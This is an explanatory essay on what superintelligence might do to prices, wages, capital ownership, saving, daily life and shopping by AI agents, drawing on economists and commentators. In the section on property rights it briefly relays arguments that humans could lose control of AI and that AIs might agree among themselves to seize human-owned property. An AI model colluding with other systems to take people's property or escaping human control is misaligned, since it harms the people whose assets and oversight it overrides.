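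| Lawyers for a dispute | Cheap by the hour, but not for the whole case | The same |

They disagree only about goods that involve a human. Imas agrees that land, energy and computing power may also stay scarce and absorb a lot of income, so things would still have prices under both views.

The plain coat would still cost something to make under either view, because the field where the sheep graze could be used for solar panels instead. But a shop with robot staff might give coats away, just as cafés give away tap water and paper napkins because charging for them would be more trouble than it's worth.

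## Would people have money to spend, and would old money still count?

Someone with no money cannot buy even a very cheap coat. Most adults get their money by working. If machines can do every job, these adults will need work that someone would still pay a person to do, or else savings, property or help from other people.

### What a worker saves

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all work, including physical work through the machines they control. Computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, feeding people and doing science. He calls all other work supplementary, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

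Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, because growth would otherwise stall. People may keep some supplementary jobs, where replacing them would waste computing power. For either kind of work, nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do her job. That cost stays above zero because the computing power has other uses.

Suppose a tailor gets as much done in a year as 100 units of computing power, and each unit could make £400 worth of goods elsewhere. Hiring her frees 100 units, so she can earn £40,000. If a town has 1,000 such tailors and 100,000 units of computing power, its output is £80 million, and half of that goes to wages. If the town gets a hundred times as much computing power, output rises to about £4 billion, and the tailors still earn £40,000 each, but their wages fall to 1 per cent of output.

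Labour's share of income could shrink fairly quickly. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 calculations a second. His lowest figure for a human brain is 10^15, which would give eight billion people about 8,000 times as much in total. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would match that total in 13 years, and ten years after that labour's share would be about a tenth of a per cent. With his highest figure for the brain, each would come ten years later.

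Better software wouldn't necessarily reduce the tailor's pay. If new programs halved the computing power needed for every job, her work would save only 50 units of it, but each unit would make twice as many goods. If only the sewing programs improved, her wage would halve unless she could switch to another job.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AI. If they did, some could move to a valley without AI, make things for each other in the old way and earn what they used to, so employers would have to match that to keep them. But some workers could still lose a lot. If a program suddenly becomes able to do the last job a well-paid specialist can do, her wage drops to the cost of the computing power it needs.

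The valley argument also assumes that workers and computing power are the only scarce things. A real valley has fields, and a power company might offer more for them than the workers could. Restrepo accepts this but replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we" own the land. But wages could fall while rents rose, which would leave a tailor who rents her flat worse off.

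### Could wages fall below the cost of food?

In an essay, Trammell shows that the effect of full automation on wages depends on details people often leave out. The table uses three of his formulas to show wages as a multiple of their starting level. M is the amount of work machines do, and L is the amount people do. Both start at 1, and then M grows.

| Output | Wage with 100 times the machines | Wage with 10,000 times the machines | Labour share with 10,000 times the machines |
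|---|---|---|---|
| (√M + √L)² | 5.5 | 50.5 | 1% |
| M + L | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| √(M + L) | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.005% |

In the first case, more machines still make people slightly more useful, so people get much richer even though nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. In the second, a machine is an exact replacement for a person, as in the tailors' town. In the third, people and machines compete for a fixed amount of land and other natural resources.

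Trammell thinks crowding would be weak, because only a small share of income goes to natural resources today. In the third formula, their share is half. If it were 5 per cent, the same increase in machines would lower wages by about a third.

Wages could also fall because workers have fewer tools. An investor can buy a sewing machine for a person to use or a robot that works alone. If robots become a hundred times as productive and nothing else improves, investors will buy robots until sewing machines are scarce enough to earn the same return. If capital receives the textbook one third of income and labour two thirds, wages fall to a tenth of their old level. They would hold steady if better methods also made each worker ten times as effective. Restrepo's workers don't face this problem because they don't need tools when they move to the valley.

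Trammell also discusses the common worry that nobody would hire a person at a decent wage if a robot could do a day's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He answers that a kilowatt-hour would then produce a lot of valuable goods, so it would sell for a lot, and so would a day of human work.

But the worker also needs food, and a day's worth contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy. A field of crops captures much less of the sun's energy than a field of solar panels. If energy were the only scarce thing, a wage worth one kilowatt-hour would buy less than half the food she needed that day, even if it could buy many coats instead. A commenter on Trammell's essay considers wages below subsistence fairly plausible. Trammell seems less worried, but he expects most people to live eventually on investments or redistribution, whatever happens to wages.

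### Who would own the machines?

The forum essay that predicts prices will survive wherever many parties trade also predicts that money will become more powerful. Today, a rich investor may fail to recognise a brilliant engineer, or she may not want to work for him. But companies could run as many copies of a brilliant AI engineer as they could afford chips for. People with capital could then buy almost any result, while people without it could no longer get rich through talent and hard work.

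The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that the rich tend to own a growing share of everything until a war or some other shock sets them back. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich bought more hammers, they earned less on each one and wages rose. They argue that after full automation, robots could use the hammers, so the rich could keep adding machines without earning much less on each, and almost all income would go to owners.

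Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their money in a house, which wouldn't be much use to a robot company. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of what the owner paid for is not land.

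High returns would also make differences in saving matter more. Suppose two families start with the same wealth, and one reinvests 90 per cent of its returns while the other reinvests 80 per cent. After 50 years, the first family is 27 per cent richer than the second if investments return 5 per cent a year, and 3.3 times as rich if they return 30 per cent. Trammell and Patel conclude that without a steep global tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the start and saved the most, or to their heirs.

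Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that workers' share of income would fall to zero. Fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete, so a machine might lose 30 per cent of its value in a year. If savers want another 3 per cent for waiting, a machine has to earn 33 per cent a year to be worth buying. Once returns fell below that, people would stop adding machines. Capital might then receive 70 or 80 per cent of income rather than all of it.

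Binder's factories, which could double every year, would easily meet this condition at first, but probably not forever, because energy and land would run short. Albrecht could be right about the end point, but by then workers might have lost most of their share. He also claims that human work would become worthless if machines could replace people perfectly, but in the second row of the table the wage doesn't change.

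Albrecht's argument about tax is stronger. If savers insist on keeping a 5 per cent return and the government takes half, an investment has to earn 10 per cent before tax. Investors then build fewer sewing machines. Workers with fewer tools earn less, so they bear part of the tax on capital.

However, this applies mainly to the years before full automation. In Restrepo's final economy, the tailor's wage depends on what a unit of computing power can make, not on how many units there are, so a tax that slowed the growth of computing would not change her wage.

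Such a tax would still be hard to collect. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor sends all new investment to the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade if returns were 5 per cent, but within a year if they were 100 per cent.

### Would an old share certificate still count?

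Shares in a robot company are worth inheriting only if somebody enforces the owner's rights. In Stratechery, Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control of it. If they kept control, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably as goods became abundant. He also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everybody already had every material thing they wanted.

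Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows if you grant all of Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but lists several they don't state: humans remain the main owners of capital, they make sensible decisions while surrounded by far cleverer minds, and everyone respects property claims of any size, even to whole galaxies. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

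Patel answers that the essay assumes property rights survive. That is a fair reply to the charge that the argument is invalid, and the essay does say that it only explores what would follow from Piketty's model. But it also advises readers who want a share of the future to start accumulating capital as early as possible, and that advice depends on property rights surviving.

Superintelligent machines might have their own reasons to respect human property. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes letting AIs own property too. He thinks that even if humans did no useful work and lived entirely on rents and dividends, the AIs would not take their property, because doing so could damage the capital markets that the AIs also used.

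Mowshowitz thinks AIs with property rights would end up with all the capital because they would be better investors. He adds that the AIs could agree to take what humans owned while still respecting each other's property, as people have often done to rich but powerless minorities. In 1972, for example, Uganda expelled most of its Asian residents and seized their businesses. Its economy suffered badly, partly because it had depended on the people who left. An economy that didn't need humans would have less to lose from taking their property.

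Ownership can also last for centuries. The Grosvenor family still owns large parts of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, which it acquired through a marriage in 1677. Its claim has survived the Industrial Revolution and two world wars. But throughout that time, humans enforced the law, and the state needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers.

Some assets might also hold their value better than others. Shares in a power station are a claim on something machines would need, while a bank balance is only a claim to a certain number of pounds. If output rose a hundredfold and the amount of money stayed the same, prices would fall and each pound would buy far more. But a central bank that wanted to keep prices steady would create more money. Someone with £10,000 in cash could then buy as many coats as she can today, but her savings would be much smaller relative to the economy.

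### Is it worth saving?

The best-known company statement about money is a warning to investors on OpenAI's website. According to heise online's *Investments are donations*, OpenAI told them that they could lose everything and should think of their investment as a donation. OpenAI also said that it may be hard to know what role money will play after AGI. According to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*, this means that AGI could make money obsolete. OpenAI's wording is more cautious, and a warning also helps protect a company from disappointed investors. Investors don't seem to have taken it too literally, since a funding round led by SoftBank valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

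Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, went further, predicting in November 2025 that money would eventually become irrelevant, although electricity and materials would still be limited. Two months later he advised people not to worry about saving for a retirement ten or twenty years away.

Musk's prediction and his advice don't depend on each other. Saving could be a poor strategy even if people still paid for everything, because they might become so rich that their savings made no difference.

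If well-being depends on the logarithm of spending, as in the planner's formula for loaves and chairs, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. Suppose a woman spends £30,000 a year now and will be able to spend £3 million a year after superintelligence, whether or not she saves. If she saves £1 and it grows to £10, each of those pounds will do her a hundredth as much good as a pound does today. Saving the pound does her as much good as spending 10p now, so she would probably do better to spend it.

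But if she loses her job and has only £3,000 a year to live on, each of the £10 does her ten times as much good as a pound does today, so the pound she saved does her as much good as £100 would today. If she had no other income, the first few pounds would be worth far more.

She doesn't know which of these will happen. If she has a 1 per cent chance of ending up with £3,000 a year and a 99 per cent chance of £3 million, her saved pound is worth about £1.10, so saving is only just worthwhile. The advice not to save is good only for people who are very sure somebody will look after them.

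But the same events that leave her without an income might also wipe out her savings. If those savings had a one in ten chance of surviving, saving would be worth it only if her chance of poverty were at least about 9 per cent.

Some people also have wants that no fixed amount of money would satisfy. Someone who wants to fund as much research as possible, or to own more than her neighbours, may still find an extra pound useful when she has millions. Mowshowitz doesn't seem to be one of them, since he would happily accept a thousand times what he has now and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies.

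Interest rates give some idea of what savers expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term rates should be high if people expect AI to make them much richer soon, because they would rather spend now than save for a time when they will have plenty. A serious risk of extinction should also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

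With the logarithmic measure, the interest rate after inflation should be roughly the growth rate people expect plus a small amount for impatience. If everyone expected growth of 30 per cent a year, lenders would want more than 30 per cent. In 2025 the American government could borrow for 30 years at about 2.5 per cent above inflation, so bond investors weren't expecting explosive growth.

Investors might still have thought explosive growth fairly likely. If savers saw a 20 per cent chance of being so rich in 30 years that a bond would hardly matter to them, they would pay 20 per cent less for the bond, which would raise its yearly interest rate by only about 0.7 percentage points. A 50 per cent chance would add only 2.3 points. People who are afraid of losing their wages may also want to save more, which pushes rates down. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't regard explosive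 growth as nearly certain, but investors could still see a one in five chance of it.

### Money without work

Paying everyone enough to live on could be cheap. If output rises a hundredfold, giving everybody today's average income would cost 1 per cent of it. Trammell and Patel point out that taxes on land and other natural resources couldn't stop inequality from growing, because these resources earn only about 5 per cent of income. But the taxes could still prevent poverty, since after hundredfold growth, 5 per cent of output would give each person five times today's average income.

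Private charity might even be enough to support everyone. According to the forum essay, if the purchasing power of American billionaires doubled about 16 times, 1 per cent of their wealth could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. At one doubling a year, that would take about 16 years, and people without other income would need support in the meantime.

How people get their share determines whether they still buy things:

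- **Basic income.** The government sends everyone cash, and they choose what to spend it on. They remain buyers even if none of them has a job.
- **A public wealth fund.** Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, so they get money to spend. Norway has a much larger fund but uses the returns to help pay for public services. Both countries' approaches would work with shares in robot companies.
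- **A share of computing power.** Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested giving people a slice of the computing power itself, which they could use, sell or donate. Anyone who sold theirs would have money to shop with.
- **Free goods.** The state gives people coats, homes and medical care. They may be able to choose between two coats, but they don't pay for either.

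People could still shop even if the state owned all the capital. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel imagine such an economy, in which AI entrepreneurs compete with each other and respond to prices, while people regularly receive cash and decide what to consume.

It is harder to predict whether governments would pay than whether they could afford to. The forum essay argues that modern states look after their people partly because they need skilled workers and willing soldiers. Once AI could do both jobs, governments would lose that reason, and strikes or mutinies would no longer threaten them. Mowshowitz says people without capital would then depend on charity from the state or the rich.

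Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier after full automation if democracy lasts. Governments let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, which would be unnecessary if robots did the work. They also suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because many of them might be able to do enormous damage, for instance with an engineered virus. A commenter replied that a virus threatens humans far more than it threatens a state run by machines, and that such a state would have good reason to keep dangerous people under control.

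Generous governments might also look after only their own citizens. Poor countries have often caught up by combining underused workers with imported machines, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working when machines no longer need workers. A woman in Norway could then receive a comfortable income from a national fund while a former garment worker in Bangladesh had no wage and no such fund to support her.

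## How different would an ordinary day be?

Even if we knew how much money the woman would have, we would know little about how she would spend an ordinary day. New technology has transformed daily life before, and the American home between 1870 and 1940 is one of the best-documented cases.

### From carrying water to turning a tap

The economist Robert Gordon (2016) writes in *The end of economic growth* that American life "changed beyond recognition" in the century after the Civil War. Before electricity, families lit their homes with candles and kerosene lamps. Lamp accidents killed thousands of people a year, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Families also had to fetch water. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), a blogger's review of Gordon's book, quotes an 1886 calculation that a typical North Carolina housewife carried water eight to ten times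 a day, walking 148 miles and moving 36 tons of it in a year.

No home in 1870 could have had a telephone, a washing machine or a refrigerator at any price, but by 1970 virtually every home that wanted them could, according to Starrett in *Has Anything Really Changed Since 1970?*. This change was slow by the standards of people who expect superintelligence. Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879. In 1940, 61 years later, 80 per cent of American homes had electric light, 70 per cent had running water and 60 per cent had an indoor flush toilet, according to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology. But Gordon thinks the change was most intense from 1910 to 1940, so many people did live through most of it in thirty years.

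Other parts of the day barely changed. Since the 1960s, Americans who recorded their whole day for surveys have slept between eight and nine hours and spent a little over an hour on meals. Cars let people travel much faster, but many responded by living further from work, and people still spend roughly an hour a day travelling.

The economist Valerie Ramey estimates that Americans spent slightly more time per person on housework and childcare in 2005 than in 1900, even though machines had made the work far less exhausting. Women of working age did about 18 hours less a week, but men did 13 hours more. Families also came to expect cleaner clothes and bigger houses, and parents spent some of the time they saved on their children. Between 1965 and 2016, mothers went from about 10 hours of childcare a week to 14, and fathers from 2.5 hours to 8.

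Our memories are a poor guide to how fast daily life can change, because most people alive today have seen nothing like the change Gordon describes. In a speech reported by Fortune (2026), Tyler Cowen told his audience that none of them was old enough to have lived through a radical technological revolution. His grandmother, born in 1905, saw cars, aeroplanes, radio and television arrive in her first fifty years.

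### Five hundred years in five

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, compares what life alongside superhuman AI might feel like to the experience of an ordinary person living in England from 1520 to 2020. This person experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so the five centuries feel like five years.

In the first year, Henry VIII breaks with Rome in February and the Spanish Armada sails in September, but in December this person still reads by candlelight and travels by horse. In the fourth year, railways appear in January, the telegraph in March, the telephone in July and electric light in August. The Great War comes at the end of that year and kills several of this person's friends.

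A hundred years can change almost nothing about how someone spends an evening, or nearly everything. Even if AI produced a century of progress in one year, we wouldn't know how much an ordinary evening would change.

The comparison assumes that AIs think about a hundred times faster than people and that nothing slower holds them up. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* offers some support for the speed. It extrapolates that an AI company could raise its automated researchers from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times by reducing the number of copies to a million. But the assumption about bottlenecks matters more.

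The table shows how many years of ordinary progress would fit into ten years. The number depends on how fast the AIs think and what share of the usual time is spent on waits that nobody can shorten, such as for a trial to finish or a building to go up.

| Share of the time that nobody can shorten | AI 5 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 48 | 500 |
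| 10% | 36 | 92 |
| 50% | 17 | 20 |

With no bottleneck, Kokotajlo's five centuries of progress take five years. If a tenth of the time progress normally takes is unavoidable waiting, a decade brings 92 years of progress, roughly the span from 1934 to now. If half of it is, a decade brings only 20 years of progress, and making the AIs faster hardly helps.

The comparison also leaves out how people got used to these changes. About twenty generations were born in England between 1520 and 2020, and each grew up with things that had puzzled its parents. If the same changes took five years, the same people would have to do all the adapting. Inventions might arrive on Kokotajlo's schedule while habits changed much more slowly, especially if, as Narayanan claims in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adapting to AI takes decades. But there could be far more AI researchers than there were inventors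 in Tudor England, so a century of historical progress per year might be too low an estimate.

### Families, games and lakes

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects superintelligence soon but thinks life in the 2030s could be much as it is now "in the most important ways". He expects people will still love their families, make things, play games and swim in lakes. He also says the decade will probably be unlike any before it in other very important ways.

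Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replies that this is a very low bar because people did all those things in 1000 BCE, and perhaps in 100,000 BCE. He thinks Altman is essentially predicting that people will be alive.

I think Mowshowitz is right about the bar, but Altman's list still fairly describes what many people care about most. It doesn't show how much the rest of life would change. The traveller in Kokotajlo's comparison could love her family and swim in lakes in all five years, including the one with the railways and the Great War.

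Altman also expects the change to feel manageable to people living through it, because wonders soon become routine. He points out that AI close to today's would have sounded crazy in 2020, yet most of us are already used to it. Mowshowitz answers that people have got used to AI mostly by ignoring it. It would be harder to ignore a robot that had taken your job than it is to ignore a chatbot.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) expects people to do familiar things in unfamiliar institutions. He thinks they will have to rebuild nearly every institution, from think tanks to governments, and that this will keep them extremely busy. America took 40 years to distribute electricity properly, and he expects AI to take less time than that but much more than a year or two.

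Cowen already works harder because of AI. Learning to use it early is so valuable that he gives up more by taking an hour off than he used to, and he thinks an 18-year-old has even more reason to work hard. He expects the extra leisure to come later, much as people today work for decades and then retire. He is 64 and doubts he will live to see it unless AI extends his life a lot.

He also predicts that people will put more effort into how they look and whom they meet, because AI will be better at knowing things. He has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4's release in 2023. If he is right that people will want to dress memorably, the woman may care more about her coat than she does now.

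But this describes a period before full automation. Cowen expects many people to gather data for AIs, even once good humanoid robots exist, and others to take part in experiments. Robots could eventually gather the data. They couldn't replace human subjects in drug trials, but it is hard to imagine most of the workforce doing that.

Buildings would probably be among the last things to change. *Tyler Cowen on AI* (2025) quotes an earlier talk in which Cowen said that no AI, however good, would lower your rent. About a fifth of English homes date from before 1919, and builders add only about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, nine in ten of the homes people will occupy in ten years are already standing. Robots could build much faster, but the main obstacle is getting the power to demolish and rebuild. Haussmann rebuilt much of central Paris in under twenty years in the nineteenth century, using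 horses and carts, because he had the emperor's backing and could demolish people's houses.

### Losing things even if it goes well

The AI researcher Katja Grace puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. She is more distressed than that risk alone would make her, because she finds it hard to imagine life carrying on normally even if people survive. She thinks superhuman AI would end or badly disrupt many things she likes, including writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, working out how to do things, and friendships in which people can be of any use to each other. She doesn't trust that the replacements would be good, or that anyone could reverse the change.

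She could still write, but her friend would no longer need her explanations if an AI could give clearer ones at any moment.

One reader accused her of status quo bias, preferring things as they are just because they are that way. He said her complaint would read much the same if you replaced "AI" with "industrial revolution", yet most people would rather live today than in the Middle Ages. That is a good point about the long run, but the people who now prefer modern life are mostly not the people who lost their livelihoods to it. Another reader said he only misses some fun if he ignores TikTok, whereas a peasant who tried to ignore the industrial revolution could lose his field to a factory and starve.

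In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed testing for this bias by asking people who object to a change whether a change in the opposite direction would be an improvement. Would Grace like her friends to need her more, as neighbours did when they had to help build each other's barns? If she says yes, her objection isn't simply an attachment to the present. If she says no, she needs a reason to think that people currently need each other about the right amount.

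Grace's own reply was that it is a bad sign when very powerful processes beyond your control swap everything in your life for something else. She suspects that people would be less relaxed about a much smaller change if it were really about to happen to them, such as being forced to move to New York City. (Her correspondent said he might rather enjoy New York.)

Chess shows that some of what she values can survive. Computers have beaten the best human players since 1997, and people still play each other and take pride in getting better. Mowshowitz points out that the game loses its meaning unless both players do without the computer. So people can keep skills that they practise for their own sake. Chess is much weaker evidence that people will still be useful, because nobody depended on chess players for things like food or medical advice.

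### A Tuesday ten years later

Suppose it is ten years after the first superintelligence, and the woman has a job, a partner and a four-year-old son.

A mother wakes at seven because she has to get to work and her son has to get to nursery. If neither of them had to go, she could get up when she liked, but she would still need to sleep. Removing that need would probably take a drug or a change to the brain, and regulators would want years of safety results before allowing either for healthy people.

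Her job would disappear only if machines could do it more cheaply than she does and her employer were free to replace her. She would also need another income for the rest of her day to stay comfortable. Days without work are already common. Nearly four in ten American adults, many of them retired, are neither working nor looking for work, and Americans over 65 watch more than four hours of television a day. It would be new for nearly all 35-year-olds to live this way.

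An AI could take over her paperwork much sooner, since that needs only software and permission to use it. *Positive visions for AI* lists filing taxes and returning parcels among the chores that nobody will remember fondly on their deathbed. She would still have to try on a new coat, but if it didn't fit, an AI could arrange the return.

A robot could cook her dinner only if there were enough robots. Altman imagines companies making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then making more. If their number then doubled every year, there would be about one for each American household after seven years and one for each household in the world after eleven. But that assumes every robot goes to a kitchen, and factories would use robots too. She might get cheap meals sooner from a robot kitchen down the road. Eating the meal with her family would take about as long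 as it does now.

Her son might have a robot nanny if it were safe with small children and his parents trusted it. Ten years after superintelligence, no one raised by robots would be twenty yet, so his parents couldn't know how such children turn out by that age, and faster thinking couldn't shorten the wait. Cautious parents might therefore keep most of the childcare and hand over the laundry, which is roughly what happened after 1965.

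The roads would mostly stay where they are, but the trip to nursery could change within ten years if the law allowed driverless cars on every road and people were willing to share them. It would take longer if everyone insisted on owning one. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy around 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all at that rate would take about 18 years.

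Companionship may be the part of the day that changes most easily. An AI friend doesn't require a factory, planning permission or a robot body, only somebody who would rather talk to it than to a person. One analysis of time diaries found that Americans spent about an hour a day with friends in person in 2003 and 34 minutes in 2019, before the pandemic. Cowen expects AI to push people back towards meeting face to face, but time with friends was already falling before chatbots were any good, so I would want evidence before relying on that prediction.

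### Could people just say no?

Altman expects many people to go on living in much the same way, while some decide to "plug in" to machines. Mowshowitz compares refusing to plug in with refusing to have a phone or a computer, except that these machines would also be competing for your job. He adds that refusing might be little disadvantage in the end, because if AI does every job better by itself, people who plug in won't be employable either.

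The Amish are the best-known test of whether a community can opt out. About 400,000 of them live in North America without owning cars or connecting their homes to the electricity grid. Their population doubles roughly every twenty years because they have large families and most of the children stay. They have turned down much of what Gordon describes, although many have running water and gas fridges.

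The Amish have help in limiting their use of technology. Each congregation decides together which technologies to allow, so a family without a car has neighbours who also travel by buggy. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Congress has excused many Amish from Social Security. The Amish also sell furniture and food to outsiders, hire drivers for long trips and go to ordinary hospitals.

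Superintelligence could make each of these harder. Outsiders might stop buying Amish tables, though people might keep paying extra for handmade furniture. Land is a bigger problem. A farmer whose land is worth $1 million might owe $10,000 a year in property tax. If solar companies bid the price of land up a hundredfold and the tax rate stayed the same, he would owe $1 million a year, while the price of milk might have fallen. He could sell a field and live very well on the money, but a community that had to keep selling fields would eventually run out of them. To stay, it would need a tax exemption, and whoever controlled the superintelligence would have to respect it.

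The rules might also be harder to enforce. An Amish bishop can see whether a family has bought a car. One of Grace's readers imagined a community that agrees to live a normal life without pain or death, in which one member secretly asks the AI for 20 extra IQ points. His neighbours might never find out, and anyone who suspected him would have a reason to do the same.

Medicine would be the hardest technology for a traditional community such as the Amish to refuse. If the community accepted a cure for ageing, great-great-grandparents would soon be running the farms, and its way of life would change anyway. If it refused, its members would die of things that no longer killed anybody else. More than 80 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults, but fewer might do so if leaving offered them another hundred years of life as well as cars and television.

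## Would choosing and buying still mean anything?

People can keep an old habit without joining a traditional community. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut used to tell a story about going out to buy one envelope. His wife told him he could order a hundred online and keep them in a cupboard. He pretended not to hear, went out, talked to people on the way and had a very good time.

In their slides for *The Coasean Singularity?*, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mention Vonnegut's story about buying an envelope as a counterpoint to their own theory. They treat the effort of shopping as a burden that AI could reduce enormously, but Vonnegut enjoyed the effort. They conclude that in future we will buy envelopes only because we want to.

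The woman could likewise spend a Saturday trying on coats long after she needed to. Whether the trip would be more than a nice day out depends on what else buying does for people.

### What buying does for people

People buy things to have them, but also to express a choice, show their status, give presents and support whoever made the goods. Superintelligence might make most goods almost free, and software might choose what people buy. These changes would weaken these reasons for buying in different ways.

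A free coat can express its wearer's taste as well as an expensive one. In *The World of Goods* (1979), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the economist Baron Isherwood argued that people use goods to communicate, for instance by bringing out the best plates for a guest. People also communicate through choices that cost nothing. Parents may argue for months about a baby's name, and other people guess a good deal about them from the one they choose. If an AI picked the name, other people would learn less about the parents.

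The marketing scholar Russell Belk argued in *Possessions and the Extended Self* (1988) that people treat their belongings as part of themselves, and may grieve for them after a burglary or a fire. Following Sartre, he said we make an object part of ourselves by controlling it, creating it or getting to know it, and he counted buying as a form of creating. If an AI chose the woman's coat, she would lose only the creating. After wearing it for five winters she could still feel it was hers, as she would with a coat inherited from her mother.

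Status is more fragile, because nobody can show off wealth with a coat that anyone can have for nothing. People who care about status would have to compete for whatever stayed scarce. Good taste would also be harder to show if everybody had an excellent AI stylist.

Presents get their meaning from both the giver's sacrifice and the giver's thought. In the early 1990s, the economist Joel Waldfogel asked students what their Christmas presents were worth to them, leaving out sentimental value, and they valued the presents at between a tenth and a third less than they had cost. An AI that knew your sister well could avoid most of that waste, but if she found out, she would learn only that you had let it choose. A free present that you chose yourself would involve no sacrifice, but it would still show that you had thought about her.

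Buying bread from a local baker helps her stay in business. If she lived comfortably on a national dividend, she wouldn't need the help, though she might still like having customers. The wish to help a seller may be weak among strangers anyway, since the buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment didn't pay more for a computer game when the money went to its designer.

| Reason for buying | If most goods cost almost nothing | If software does the choosing |
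|---|---|---|
| Having the thing | Easier, perhaps without paying | Easier, if the software knows what you want |
| Expressing a choice | Little changes | Weaker, unless you set the aim or check the result |
| Showing status | Possible only with goods that stay scarce | Wealth still shows, but taste hardly does |
| Giving a present | Less sacrifice | Less thought |
| Supporting a maker | Matters less if makers don't need money | Works if you tell the software to do it |

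Delegating the choice therefore threatens the meaning of buying at least as much as low prices do, and it can happen before superintelligence arrives.

### From advice to standing orders

Horton and colleagues divide buying into tasks, such as working out what you want, making a shortlist, comparing prices, agreeing terms, paying, and handling returns. An AI that only recommends coats helps with the shortlist and leaves the decision to the buyer. If she delegates the purchase, the AI also chooses a coat and pays. If she gives it a standing instruction, it also decides when she needs a new coat.

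Horton and colleagues also rank the instructions someone might give an AI by how specific they are, using a barbecue as the example. A user could ask for a Big Green Egg, which is a particular brand, or for any barbecue of that type, or for any barbecue at all. She could ask for good food and time with her family. Or she could ask the AI to maximise her family's well-being within a budget, in which case it might decide that they would rather have a holiday. They expect people to give vaguer instructions as AI gets better.

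People could give up most of their choices this way without anyone forcing them to. Suppose an agent picks the wrong coat one time in ten, and each mistake costs the woman £50 in money and trouble. Checking its choice saves her £5 on average. The check takes ten minutes, which is worth £3.33 if she values her time at £20 an hour, so she should check. Once the agent is wrong only one time in fifty, checking saves her £1 on average and isn't worth her time. She should still check when it picks a house, because a mistake there could cost £50,000.

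By late 2026 people can delegate simple purchases, while standing instructions exist mostly in narrow forms such as subscriptions. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. Two months later Google announced a tool that tracks a product's price and, with the shopper's permission, buys it when the price falls far enough. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment system that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The system uses digitally signed "mandates" to cover payments that an agent starts.

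The law is less ready, and according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the legal frameworks for AI models that trade on our behalf "simply don't exist yet". If an agent buys the wrong thing, somebody has to pay for the mistake. Horton and colleagues point out that if people could get out of a deal by blaming their agent, nobody would accept orders from agents.

### A thousand tacos

Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market to find out how well AI agents shop. In the larger version, 100 AI assistants bought things for imaginary customers from 300 imaginary businesses, which had their own AI agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music.

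An order was worth twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If a customer's meal costs $10 on average, getting it for $9 from a restaurant that meets all her requirements leaves her $11 better off. Getting the same food for $7 from a restaurant without the parking she needs leaves her $7 worse off.

When each assistant started with the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The assistants did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading companies' models still did better than someone who knew every menu and price but not which restaurants had the extras.

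Longer lists of search results made the assistants worse at shopping. When the list grew from three results to a hundred, the customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (with its reasoning limited) and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. This undermines a common argument for shopping agents, that they will compare everything on sale.

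In 60 to 100 per cent of cases, the assistants also accepted the first offer they received, and they hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues say this gives fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the smallest they report, for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, was 4.5-fold. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but if assistants never wait for a second, a restaurant gains more by answering faster than by improving its food.

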